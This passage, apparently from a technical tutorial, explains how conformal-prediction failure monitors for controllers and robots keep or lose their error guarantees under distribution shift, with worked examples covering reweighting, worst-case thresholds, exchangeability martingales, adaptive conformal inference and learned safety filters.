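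Dropping old errors helps EnbPI follow gradual changes, but its models never change. *Ensemble Conformalized Quantile Regression for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) explains that if the process changes a lot, the models eventually stop describing it. A short list of recent errors can keep the coverage right, but the intervals widen as the errors grow. For a failure flag, that could be worse than losing coverage, because if the score is itself a forecast error, the threshold rises with it, and a controller that deteriorates slowly enough may never set off the flag.

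## Distribution shift of known or bounded size

A slowly deteriorating controller is one cause of *distribution shift*, a difference between the distribution that produced the calibration set and the one that produces new cases. Whether a shift breaks a flag's guarantee depends on what changed and on which days the engineer used for calibration. An engineer who knows something about the shift, or assumes a limit on its size, can sometimes repair the guarantee.

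### What can change

Researchers usually describe a shift in terms of inputs, such as a day's temperature and demand, and an outcome, here whether the controller fails.

- *Covariate shift*: the mix of inputs changes, but any given input leads to failure as often as before. Hot days might become more common, for example.
- *Label shift*: failures become more or less frequent, but they happen under the same mix of inputs as past failures, and good days look like past good days.
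- *Concept shift*: the same inputs lead to failure more or less often than before, perhaps because households have installed solar panels that the monitor does not measure.

Under label shift, failures become more or less common, but the distribution of scores within failures and within good days stays the same. The bound on the miss rate therefore still holds if the threshold was calibrated only on failures, as does the bound on the false alarm rate if it was calibrated only on good days. For example, if a monitor has 5% for both error rates and failures rise from one day in 100 to one in 20, both rates would stay at 5%, but the share of its flags that are true would rise from 16% to 50%.

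Covariate shift usually breaks the guarantee. The monitor that missed half of storm failures and no others had a miss rate of 5% when storms caused 10% of failures. If storms become more common and cause 40% of failures, its miss rate rises to 20%.

The miss bound holds under some concept shifts but not others. If worn equipment doubles the chance of failure under every input, the mix of inputs among failures stays the same, and the bound holds. But if the new solar panels cause failures on mild, sunny days, when the controller used to be reliable, the scores on those days may be low, and the monitor could miss nearly all of the new failures.

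Most methods for handling shift assume that only the inputs change. Liu, Levis and colleagues (2024), who combine records from several hospitals in *Multi-Source Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, think this assumption is unlikely to hold in practice and consider the one behind label shift just as strong. Ai and Ren (2024) point out in *Not all distributional shifts are equal* that an operator can measure how new inputs have changed, but cannot tell from inputs alone whether they now lead to different outcomes.

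### Reweighting the calibration cases

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) restores the guarantee by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new conditions. Each input *x* is weighted by the *likelihood ratio* *w*(*x*), its probability under the new conditions divided by its probability under the old ones.

Suppose the utility has 20 good days for calibration, of which 4 were hot and 16 mild. Next summer it expects 60% of good days to be hot, up from 20%. A hot day then gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and a mild day gets 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Each day's share of the total is

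*w*(*x*ᵢ) / [*w*(*x*₁) + … + *w*(*x*ₙ) + *w*(*x*ₙ₊₁)],

where *x*ₙ₊₁ is the new day. The threshold is the lowest calibration score for which the days at or below it have a combined share of at least 1 − α. The new day's own share counts as an infinitely high score, as in the unweighted method.

An example with one calibration day and one new day shows why this works. Suppose we know that one was hot and the other mild, but not which. The probability that the new day was the hot one is proportional to 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the probability that it was the mild one is proportional to 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The odds are 6 to 1, the same as the ratio of the weights. The rest of the argument is the same as in the original proof, except that the *n* + 1 cases now have known, unequal probabilities of being the new one instead of equal ones.

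Suppose also that hot days always score higher than mild ones, and that the utility tolerates false alarms on 20% of good days. The unweighted threshold is the 17th smallest score, the lowest of the four hot ones. A new hot day exceeds it with probability 4/5, so next summer 48% of good days would have a false alarm. With weighting, the total weight on a new hot day is 20 + 3 = 23, and the threshold is the highest of the four hot scores. A new hot day exceeds that with probability 1/5, so false alarms would fall to 12% of good days.

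The same weights work for a threshold calibrated on failures. Under covariate shift, an input that becomes three times as common also produces three times as many failures, so the mix of failures changes by the same ratios. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, because any constant factor cancels in the formula.

Reweighting has a price, which Tibshirani and colleagues describe using the *effective sample size*,

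(*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ)² / (*w*₁² + … + *w*ₙ²).

For the 20 days, the effective sample size is 20²/(4 × 9 + 16 × 0.25) = 400/40 = 10, so the threshold varies by chance about as much as one from 10 unweighted days. The new day's own share of the total weight can also be too large. On a hot day it is 3/23, or 13%. At a tolerance of 10%, the threshold on hot days would therefore be infinite, and the monitor would never flag the days that matter most.

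Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. They resampled the test cases to create a known shift in two of the five inputs. Weighting raised the prediction ranges' coverage of the shifted cases from 82.2% to 90.8%, against a target of 90%. It also made coverage vary more between repetitions, which the smaller effective sample size fully explained.

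In practice, the engineer usually has to estimate the ratio. One way is to train a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. If it gives an input a probability *p* of being new, the weight is *p*/(1 − *p*). This method requires no outcomes, and in the wing test it gave 91.0% coverage with either of two classifiers. One of them sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, which would have made the weight infinite, so its probabilities were limited to between 0.01 and 0.99.

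*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows that an estimated ratio can make the threshold less variable than the true ratio does, if the estimate uses the calibration inputs. For example, if 6 of the 20 calibration days happened to be hot, the true weights would give hot days 72% of the calibration weight instead of the intended 60%. Weights estimated from those same days would correct for the chance excess of hot days.

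The likelihood ratio is much harder to estimate when inputs are complex. Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) warn in *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression* that estimates may be inaccurate for data such as images, and that the error carries over into the coverage. Their method avoids estimating the whole ratio but still needs inputs from the new conditions. The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) uses a stricter tolerance and a cap on the ratios to get a guarantee for the threshold in use.

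A utility can know the ratio for a new mix of familiar days if it can forecast the mix. An engineer who deliberately oversamples difficult days in simulation also knows the ratio, having chosen it. But if no calibration day was hot, the ratio for hot days is infinite, and there are no hot-day records to reweight.

### Fixed weights and total variation distance

Another approach is to accept some loss of coverage and bound it. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event, and it ranges from 0 to 1. A score above the threshold is such an event. If the distribution of scores on good days shifts by a distance of 0.03 between last year and next year, and the new day is independent of the calibration days, a false alarm rate of 5% can rise to at most 8%.

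Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a version in which every past day may have a different distribution and the days may depend on each other. The engineer gives each past day a weight *w*ᵢ between 0 and 1, chosen without looking at the data, and the new day gets a weight of 1. The threshold then follows from the weights as before. The loss of coverage is at most

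(*w*₁*d*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*d*ₙ) / (1 + *w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ).

Here *d*ᵢ is the total variation distance between the original sequence of scores and the sequence with day *i* and the new day swapped. If the days are independent, *d*ᵢ is at most twice the total variation distance between the two days' score distributions. This bound can be much smaller for scores than for full records of each day, because changes that don't affect the score don't add to the distance.

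Suppose the score distribution drifts so that each past day's distribution is 0.0005 further from tomorrow's for every day of its age. With 199 independent good days and equal weights, the formula gives a possible coverage loss of up to about 10 percentage points, so a 5% false alarm rate could rise to 15%. If each day instead gets 0.98 times the weight of the day after it, the possible loss falls to about 4.5 points, but the effective sample size drops from 199 to about 95.

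The factor by which the weights shrink has to be greater than 1 − α. When α = 0.05, a factor of 0.95 or less gives the new day more than 5% of the weight. The threshold is then infinite and the monitor never raises the flag.

If the days are exchangeable, every *d*ᵢ is zero and fixed weights do not reduce coverage. Barber and colleagues note that the guarantee can fail with likelihood-ratio weights if they correct for a shift that did not happen. In a test on Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below the 90% target for a long stretch, while coverage with fixed weights stayed close to it.

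The distances are usually unknown because each one involves tomorrow's distribution, from which the utility will see a single day. Barber and colleagues say that anyone who uses the method implicitly assumes the weighted distances are small.

An assumption about how often new conditions occur can be easier to defend. If at most 2% of next year's good days are of a kind never recorded, and the rest follow last year's distribution, the distance is at most 0.02 whatever the new days look like. A 5% false alarm rate can then rise to at most 7%, even if every new day has a false alarm.

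This works less well for missed failures, because a rare condition can cause a large share of all failures. Suppose ice storms, which the utility has never recorded, occur on one day in 500 and always cause a failure. If failures happen on one day in 100 overall, ice storms cause a fifth of them. A monitor that misses all of the ice-storm failures and 5% of the rest has a miss rate of 24%.

### Thresholds for the worst case

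Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, set a threshold that is strict enough for every shift up to a stated size. They allow several measures of size, including the chi-squared divergence *v*, which is the average of (*w* − 1)² over the old distribution, where *w* is again the likelihood ratio. For the hot days, *v* = 0.2 × (3 − 1)² + 0.8 × (0.5 − 1)² = 1.

If a threshold has an error rate of δ under the old distribution, then its error rate after any shift of size *v* is at most

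δ + √(*v*δ(1 − δ)).

The change in the error rate equals the covariance between the likelihood ratio and the occurrence of an error. This covariance cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations, √*v* and √(δ(1 − δ)).

The engineer chooses δ so that this worst case equals the tolerance, then calibrates in the usual way with δ. The table gives results for a tolerance of 5%. Its second column illustrates *v* by giving the new share of a group, such as stormy days, that used to make up 10% of cases.

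| Size of shift, *v* | Group's share rises from 10% to | Worst error rate without adjustment | δ needed to stay at 5% | Calibration cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5% | 5% | 19 |
| 0.01 | 13% | 7.2% | 3.2% | 30 |
| 0.1 | 19% | 11.9% | 1.4% | 74 |
| 1 | 40% | 26.8% | 0.23% | 438 |

If failures occur once every 100 days, a bound on missed failures that still holds under a shift of size 0.1 requires 20 years of records, and one that holds under a shift of size 1 requires 120 years. The threshold also has to be so low that false alarms would probably be common.

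In the example with 20 hot and mild days, protecting against every shift of size 1 at a tolerance of 20% would require at least 33 days. Reweighting worked with 20 because it used the direction of the shift, toward hot days, as well as its size. Ai and Ren therefore combine the two methods, reweighting for the measured change in inputs and keeping the worst-case adjustment for changes in how inputs lead to outcomes. They found that guarding against the worst change in both together can be overly conservative.

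The weak point is the choice of *v*. Cauchois and colleagues propose ways to estimate a plausible amount of shift from existing data, but they call their approach "still heuristic". When they resampled test cases from nine public datasets along the direction in which the inputs varied most, ordinary prediction ranges often fell short of their 95% coverage target, even when the shift was small. Variation within old data is a reasonable guide to future shifts of the same sort, but it gives little information about a new cause of failure.

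If a new condition produces scores in the familiar range, *v* can still be finite, because the theorem depends only on the distributions of scores. But if it produces failures with lower scores than the old conditions could produce, *v* is infinite and no finite adjustment is enough. When the true shift exceeds the assumed size, the possible error rate rises gradually. If the engineer prepares for 0.1 and the true shift is 1, the error rate can reach about 13%, compared with 27% without any adjustment.

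### Calibrating on deliberately perturbed runs

Engineers can also create new conditions instead of waiting for them to arise. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots that follow written instructions. It starts from the SAFE detector, in which a small neural network computes a risk score from the controller's internal activity at each step. SAFE raises the flag when the score leaves a band calibrated on successful runs.

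SAFECAST adds runs under altered conditions to the data used to train the risk score and calibrate the band. The researchers placed irrelevant objects in the scene or reworded the instruction, then ran the same controller again. With the real robot, they also used cluttered backgrounds and unfamiliar objects.

The tests covered two controllers, π₀ and OpenVLA, with 2,406 simulated runs each in conditions that differed from the original ones. π₀ failed in 36% of its runs and OpenVLA in 71%. The tests also included π₀ and a variant, π₀-FAST, on a real robot arm. The table gives two measures, both averaged over 30 repetitions. One is F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of flags that are correct, and has a perfect score of 1. F1 is also averaged over tolerances from 10% to 90%.

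| Test | F1, flagging every run | F1, SAFE | F1, SAFECAST | Area, SAFE | Area, SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| π₀, real | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| π₀-FAST, real | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE in every test, but with the real π₀, flagging every run would have given a higher F1 than either method.

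Rajaprakash and colleagues plotted the share of failures caught against the false alarm rate and measured the area under only the part of the curve between tolerances of 10% and 90%. Both detectors scored below 0.5 with the real π₀, but this doesn't show that they were worse than guessing, because random guessing gets 0.5 only when the area is measured under the whole curve. On the scale used here, flagging every run gets 0. If the false alarm rates had exactly matched the tolerances, random guessing would have got 0.40 and a perfect detector 0.80. The actual rates differed between methods, so no single number represents guessing.

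A larger area also doesn't necessarily mean better detection, since the area grows when the false alarm rates cover a wider range. One version of SAFECAST used the altered runs only for calibration and kept SAFE's risk score unchanged. The area for the simulated π₀ still rose from 0.33 to 0.44, which only a change in the band's shape or in the range of false alarm rates could have caused. The largest gain from full SAFECAST, with OpenVLA, was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but the other three gains were.

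Adding alterations to lighting, table surface and grammar generally gave worse results than using only irrelevant objects and reworded instructions. A risk score trained in simulation and calibrated on altered real runs had an F1 of 0.52 on the real robot, compared with 0.48 for one trained and calibrated only on real runs.

Rajaprakash and colleagues do not assume that the altered runs are exchangeable with the originals, and state that their method does not restore the formal guarantee under arbitrary shifts. For the real π₀, they had 14 ordinary and 9 altered successful runs for calibration. A threshold calibrated on all 23 runs would have a guarantee only for new runs drawn from the same mixture, and nobody knows whether real use resembles that mixture. Neither F1 nor the area shows whether the false alarm rate stayed near its tolerance.

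### Testing whether exchangeability has broken

All of these repairs rest on assumptions that may be wrong, so an operator needs a way to notice when they are. The operator can compute a conformal p-value for each new case by comparing it with all earlier cases, breaking ties at random. If the cases are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so a long run of low ones is evidence of a shift.

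The evidence can be measured by the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets on each p-value before seeing it. One simple bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5 − *p*, so a p-value of 0.1 turns $1 into $1.40, and one of 0.9 turns it into $0.60. If the p-values are uniform, the average multiplier is 1, and the gambler's money is a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value.

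The chance that the gambler ever reaches $100 in a fair game is at most 1 in 100. To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching $100. Stopping doesn't make a fair game profitable, so the expected amount at any time is still $1. If more than 1% of such gamblers had reached $100, their money alone would bring the average above $1. This result, *Ville's inequality*, holds however long the game lasts, so an operator can check the total every day and the risk of a false alarm stays at or below 1%. A false alarm here means wrongly concluding that the data have changed, which is separate from a false alarm by the failure flag.

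An ordinary martingale can also raise an alarm over a harmless change. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by computing its p-values with likelihood-ratio weights. A second martingale monitors only the inputs, and when it detects a change, the program begins to estimate the ratio and reweight. The main martingale then grows only if reweighting fails to account for the new data.

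This also helps with diagnosis. If only the input martingale grows, the inputs have changed in a way that reweighting can handle. If both grow, the inputs have probably moved too far from the calibration data. If only the main martingale grows, the same inputs are probably leading to different outcomes. In a test on medical spending data, the ordinary martingale raised an alarm after the inputs changed, even though the change made the prediction ranges cover more cases. The weighted martingale raised no alarm, and its ranges became narrower.

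A later revision of the paper corrected its main theorem. Weighted p-values are independent only if each new case doesn't depend on the order of past cases, though it may depend on their values. The covariate shift in the experiments meets this condition, but a grid doesn't if tomorrow is more like today than like last month. Seasonal change is also a problem, because a daily test that starts in spring could raise an alarm in summer even if every year is the same.

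Detection also takes time. Prinster and colleagues measured the delay on three datasets after a change in how inputs led to outcomes. With the probability of ever raising a false alarm limited to 1%, their method took an average of 116, 173 and 190 cases to detect the change, which would be about four to six months for a utility with one case a day. A method that tracked the error rate directly took more than three times as long.

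The scores in these tests were prediction errors, so the operator also needed to know each outcome. A failure flag's score is usually available at once. A test on that score alone can detect a general rise or fall in the scores, but not a concept shift that leaves them unchanged. Prinster and colleagues mention work by others on estimating unobserved outcomes, but an estimate based on the old relationship between inputs and outcomes may miss a change in that relationship.

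Testing a miss bound is even slower, because the test uses only failures. If it needed 116 failures, the utility would wait about 32 years for an alarm. When outcomes arrive quickly, adaptive conformal inference can correct the threshold without waiting for one.

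## Adaptive conformal inference

*Adaptive conformal inference* (ACI) adjusts the threshold after every outcome, moving it up after an error and slightly down otherwise. Gibbs and Candès introduced it for data whose distribution changes in unknown ways. It works without estimating the change or assuming a limit on its size, but it guarantees only the average error rate over a long period, not the probability of an error on the next case.

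### The update

Suppose the utility's monitor forecasts the lowest voltage of the next hour. The score is how far the measured voltage falls below the forecast. With a threshold of *q*, the monitor sets a lower limit at the forecast minus *q* and raises the flag if this limit is under 0.95. An error is an hour in which the voltage falls below the lower limit. ACI needs the outcome of every hour, and for now we assume it is available, even when the fallback takes over.

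Split conformal prediction computes the threshold from a fixed error rate α. ACI uses a level αₜ that changes over time, so that the threshold at step *t* is the score that a share 1 − αₜ of past scores do not exceed. After each outcome, the level changes to

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, α is the target error rate, and γ is the *step size*.

This example uses a target of 5% and γ = 0.005, the step size that Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments. An hour without an error raises αₜ by 0.005 × 0.05 = 0.00025, and an error lowers it by 0.005 × 0.95 = 0.00475. One error therefore cancels 19 hours without one. The table covers five hours and uses a fixed list of 1,000 past scores.

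| Hour | αₜ | Threshold, as a rank among the 1,000 scores | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05000 | 950th smallest | No |
| 2 | 0.05025 | 950th | Yes |
| 3 | 0.04550 | 955th | Yes |
| 4 | 0.04075 | 960th | No |
| 5 | 0.04100 | 959th | |

In practice, the monitor also adds new scores to the list and drops old ones. Gibbs and Candès found that a much smaller γ made ACI behave like a fixed threshold, and a larger γ made the threshold more volatile.

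### Why the average error rate approaches the target

The proof has two steps, and the first bounds αₜ. If αₜ falls below 0, ACI uses an infinite threshold, which makes an error impossible, so the next update raises αₜ. If αₜ rises above 1, the threshold is minus infinity, which makes an error certain, so the next update lowers it. No update is larger than γ, so αₜ always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.

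The second step adds up the updates. Let *E* be the number of errors in *T* steps and *z* the level after the last of them. All the intermediate levels cancel, which leaves

*z* = α₁ + γ(*T*α − *E*).

Rearranging gives

*E*/*T* − α = (α₁ − *z*)/(γ*T*).

Because *z* lies between −γ and 1 + γ, the gap between the error rate and the target is at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ)/(γ*T*).

With α₁ = α = 0.05 and γ = 0.005, the bound is 0.955/(0.005*T*), or 191/*T*. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 1 percentage point takes 19,100 steps, which is about 2.2 years of hourly data or 52 years of daily data.

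Most of that time is needed to rule out an error rate too far below the target. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) gives separate limits for deviations above and below the target. The error rate can exceed the target by at most (α₁ + γ)/(γ*T*), which is 11/*T* here. After 1,100 steps, or 46 days of hourly data, the utility can therefore be sure the error rate is at most 6%.

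That figure is for errors counted from the start, when αₜ is 0.05. If a long period with few errors has raised αₜ to 0.5, the next stretch can contain up to 101 more errors than the target rate allows.

The proof makes no assumption about the data, so the average would stay within these limits even if an opponent knew the threshold and chose every voltage to defeat it.

### What the average leaves open

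The guarantee does not restrict when errors occur. Suppose a 10-hour storm occurs once every 200 hours, with every storm score above the threshold and every other score below it. The 10 errors lower αₜ from 0.05 to 0.0025, and the 190 calm hours raise it back to exactly 0.05. Each cycle has the guaranteed 5% error rate, but the lower limit fails in every hour of every storm.

A larger step size would help here. With γ = 0.05, two errors make the threshold infinite for 18 hours, which covers the rest of the storm. But the flag then stays up the whole time, regardless of the forecast.

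The guaranteed error rate is also a share of all hours, not of failures. If the voltage falls below 0.95 without a flag, it must also have fallen below the monitor's lower limit, so every missed failure counts as an error. In the long run, then, missed failures occur in at most 5% of hours. But if failures occur in only 1% of hours, a monitor could miss them all and still meet this target.

A miss rate of 10% would require a target of 0.1% of hours. At γ = 0.005, a single error would push αₜ from 0.001 to about −0.004, and each later hour would raise it by only 0.000005. The flag would stay up for 799 hours, more than a month. A smaller γ avoids this but reacts more slowly. The utility could instead run ACI on failures alone, which would bound the miss rate directly. With the original 5% target and step size, however, it would need 1,100 failures to be sure of a miss rate below 6%. If failures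 occur in 1% of hours, collecting that many would take more than 12 years.

A rule that ignores the data can also meet the guarantee. Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* that a method can alternate between predicting that anything is possible and predicting that nothing is. For a 5% target, the first prediction would keep the fallback running for 19 hours out of 20, and the second would let the learned controller run unchecked for the remaining hour. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes such a rule as a baseline, and its average coverage is perfect although its predictions are useless.

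This weakness is partly unavoidable. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) notes that, on arbitrary data, a method could guarantee coverage at each step only by allowing nearly every outcome at every step. A method can still guarantee average coverage, but *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) stresses that this does not ensure reliable coverage at any particular moment.

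### Evidence that ACI does better than its guarantee

ACI does use the data, so the alternating rule is a criticism of the guarantee more than of the method. Gibbs and Candès prove a stronger result for conditions that change slowly. They assume that the environment moves among hidden states according to fixed probabilities, that the score and calibration set stay fixed, and that ACI has run long enough to settle down. In each state, some ideal level would give exactly the target error rate. If *D* is the average change in this ideal level from one step to the next, the average squared gap between the actual error probability and the target is at most

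*L*[(1 + γ)*D*/γ + γ/2].

*L* describes how steeply the error probability can change with the level, and equals 1 in the ideal case.

If the step size γ is small, the threshold follows changes too slowly, which increases the first term. If it is large, the threshold jumps around even when nothing has changed, which increases the second. The best choice of γ is √(2*D*).

With *L* = 1, γ = 0.005 and no change in the ideal level, the bound is 0.0025. Its square root is 0.05, so the typical gap may be as large as 5 percentage points, which is a lot for a 5% target. If the ideal level moves by an average of 0.0000125 an hour, or about 0.11 over a year, the typical gap may be as large as 7 points. Gibbs and Candès do not expect their assumptions to hold exactly in any real setting, but they consider the result representative of how ACI behaves.

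Their experiments are more encouraging. In one, they predicted the daily volatility of 12 stocks with a 90% coverage target and measured coverage over moving windows of 500 trading days. ACI's local coverage stayed within the range expected from independent errors at a constant 10% rate. A fixed level failed clearly on four of the stocks, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. In a replay of the 2020 US election night, with about 3,000 counties reporting from east to west, the fixed level's coverage dropped whenever the count reached a new time zone, but ACI's did not.

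A window of 500 trading days is about two years, however, so a week of poor coverage might not show up in these results. The results also depended on the score, which Gibbs and Candès computed by dividing each forecast error by the predicted volatility. Without that division, ACI's coverage strayed much further from the target, because the typical size of the errors changed with the market.

### What the later versions repair

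The best step size depends on how fast conditions change, which nobody knows in advance. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès (2022) run several copies of ACI with different step sizes. After each outcome, they find the highest level that would have avoided an error and penalise each copy according to how far its level was from that value. With a 5% target error rate, the penalty for a level that was too high is 19 times the penalty for one that was too low by the same amount. The method then picks a copy at random, favouring those with low recent penalties. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) gives a version that uses a weighted average of the copies instead.

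An earlier method, AgACI, also combined several step sizes but gave old and recent performance similar weight. After a long period of slow drift, it could therefore react too slowly to a sudden change.

Bhatnagar and colleagues go further and start a new copy at every step, each with a limited lifetime, so that some copies have seen only recent data. Their theorem gives an upper bound on *regret*, the method's total penalty minus that of the best fixed threshold in hindsight, over every stretch of time. Low regret rules out the alternating rule, because that rule's penalties are large. But for a window of 20 steps, the length used in their experiments, the bound is larger than the greatest possible total penalty, so every rule satisfies it.

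The experiments are better evidence. Bhatnagar and colleagues tested the methods on 4,227 daily series from business, finance and other fields, with a 90% coverage target, and looked for the 20-step window in which each method's coverage was furthest from that target. With one of three forecasting models, the average gap was 47 percentage points for split conformal prediction, 31 for the 2022 method of Gibbs and Candès, and 21 for the new method. Part of the remaining gap is due to chance, since even a perfect threshold has a 13% probability of four or more errors in 20 independent steps. Much of the improvement came from adjusting the threshold itself instead of the level αₜ, a simpler change that reduced the 2022 method's gap from 31 to 24 points. A directly adjusted threshold can keep rising, whereas one taken from past scores cannot exceed the highest of them unless it becomes infinite.

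*Conformal PID control* combines this direct adjustment with a correction for accumulated coverage errors and a forecast of future scores, according to *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026). It is named after the standard industrial controller, which reacts to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. The forecast could raise the threshold before a predictable evening peak, whereas ACI would raise it only after making errors.

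Another problem is that a constant step size never lets the threshold settle, even when conditions are stable. Shrinking the steps over time fixes this. Gui and colleagues describe a version with steps of *ct*^−(1−β), where *c* sets their initial size and β, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly they shrink. If the scores lie between 0 and *B*, the gap between the average error rate and the target is at most

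((*B* + *c*)/*c*) × *T*^−β.

If β is below 1/2 and the cases are independent draws from one well-behaved distribution, the threshold converges to the correct one, but the guarantee tightens more slowly. With *B* = *c* = 1 and β = 0.4, guaranteeing a gap of at most 1 percentage point takes about 566,000 steps, or 65 years of hourly data. Shrinking step sizes also make the monitor respond more slowly to late changes.

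Gui and colleagues prove that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. A perfectly calibrated threshold makes errors at random, and over 10,000 independent steps at 5%, the number of errors has a standard deviation of 22. The number would exceed the target of 500 by more than 11 about 30% of the time, whereas ACI with γ = 0.005 never exceeds it by that much. To keep the count so close to the target, a method must sometimes use a threshold that could already be identified as wrong. The conflict disappears once the permitted gap between the error rate and its target shrinks no faster than 1/√*T*.

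Their own method uses the ordinary split conformal threshold until one more error, or one more success, would break the permitted gap. It then predicts everything or nothing for one step. This alternating rule is useless on its own but works well here as an occasional correction. In simulations of 250,000 steps with unchanging conditions, the method stayed closer to the ideal predictions than ACI with shrinking steps, which has the same long-run guarantee.

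*Conformal decision theory* removes the prediction range and adjusts the decision itself. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes it as extending ACI from counting errors to controlling the average of any loss the user defines. For example, a robot could adjust how close it passes to pedestrians according to a penalty for passing too close. The adding-up argument still works, but only if the most cautious setting keeps the loss below the target. ACI meets this condition by definition, because an infinite threshold cannot produce an error. In a physical system, it depends on whether a safe action exists, and a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has none.

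### Switching to a learned safe policy

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) presents Adaptive Conformal Filtering (ACoFi), which applies ACI to the handover between two policies. A *task policy* pursues a goal with little or no regard for safety, and a *safe policy* takes over when the task policy's next action looks dangerous. The safe policy is also learned, and nobody has verified it.

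Both policies work from camera images, which a neural network compresses into a short description of the situation. A second network estimates a *safety value*, roughly the smallest distance to an obstacle over the rest of the run if the safe policy is in charge from now on. A negative value predicts a collision. The usual approach is to switch whenever the predicted value of the task policy's action is below a fixed threshold ε. ACoFi adds a margin that depends on how wrong recent predictions have been:

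1. Predict the safety value *Q* of the chosen action, then carry out the action.
2. Use the next image to compute a revised value *R* = 0.02*l* + 0.98 min(*l*, *V*), where *l* is the present distance to the nearest obstacle, as estimated from the image, and *V* is the safety value of the new situation.
3. Record the score max(*Q* − *R*, 0), which measures how much the prediction overstated safety.
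4. Count an error if the score is above the current margin *q*, and update αₜ as in ACI.
5. Compute the new margin *q* from the past scores. Let the task policy act only if the predicted value of its next action is at least *q* + 0.98ε + 0.02*l*. Otherwise, use the safe policy.

If there is no error, *R* is at least *Q* − *q*. Since *R* is also at most 0.02*l* + 0.98*V*, the new safety value satisfies

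*V* ≥ (*Q* − *q* − 0.02*l*)/0.98.

For a task action that passed the test in step 5, the right-hand side is at least ε. A task action can therefore lead to a value below ε only if the monitor makes an error, and in the long run such actions account for at most a fraction α of all steps.

Huriot and colleagues also state that at least 1 − α of the task policy's own steps will meet the limit. This does not follow, because all the errors could occur while the task policy is in charge. If α is 20% and the task policy takes 58% of the steps, up to 35% of its steps could break the limit.

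The first test simulated a car that had to reach a goal five times while avoiding two obstacles. The networks were trained with constant speed and exact steering, and the test then disturbed one or both at random. The table shows averages over 16 runs of about 600 steps, with α = 0.2. A violation is a step with a learned safety value at or below ε.

| Conditions | Violations, task policy alone | Violations, fixed threshold | Violations, ACoFi | Safe-policy steps, fixed threshold | Safe-policy steps, ACoFi |
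|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Speed disturbed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Steering disturbed | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Both disturbed | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

ACoFi had fewer violations in every condition, but it also used the safe policy more often. A higher fixed threshold might have done as well, although Huriot and colleagues chose theirs as the best balance between safety and reaching the goal.

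The second test is more convincing. A simulated car had to reach a series of goals among fixed and movable obstacles, and each policy had 25 runs of 1,000 steps. With α = 0.2, ACoFi used the safe policy in 424 steps per run and had 36 violations, compared with 435 steps and 140 violations for the fixed threshold. ACoFi reached 1.20 goals per run and the fixed threshold 1.16, while the unfiltered task policy reached 5.92 with 287 violations. Lowering α to 0.1 reduced ACoFi's violations to 20 and its goals to 0.80.

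The theorem does not explain these results. In the first test, the task policy had violations in about 3% of steps without any filter, well under the 20% limit. In the second, the fixed threshold also met the limit, with 14%. The benefit came from a margin that grew when predictions became unreliable.

The violations are also measured against a learned estimate, not against collisions. ACoFi records an error when the safety network's prediction disagrees with the network's own later estimate. A network that has never learned to recognise glass doors may give a high safety value before the door and again one step closer, so ACoFi would record no error before the collision. Huriot and colleagues assume that changes in the network's errors track changes in real safety, and they call the guarantee "soft". They do not report how often the cars hit an obstacle.

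### Counting how bad an error was

ACI treats a voltage just under the limit and a blackout as the same error. Wu and colleagues call this "severity-blindness". In their version, an error counts as

1 + β*c*,

where *c* is the cost of leaving the safe region, from 0 for staying inside to 1 for the worst case, and β sets how much the cost matters. The update subtracts this larger number in place of 1, so a severe failure widens the safety margin much more than a harmless forecasting error.

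By the adding-up argument, the average of these weighted errors approaches α. Each departure from the safe region counts for at least 1, so in the long run departures occur in at most a fraction α of steps. Each also counts for at least β*c*, so the long-run average cost is at most α/β. A designer can set α to the tolerable frequency of failures, then choose β so that α/β is the tolerable average cost.

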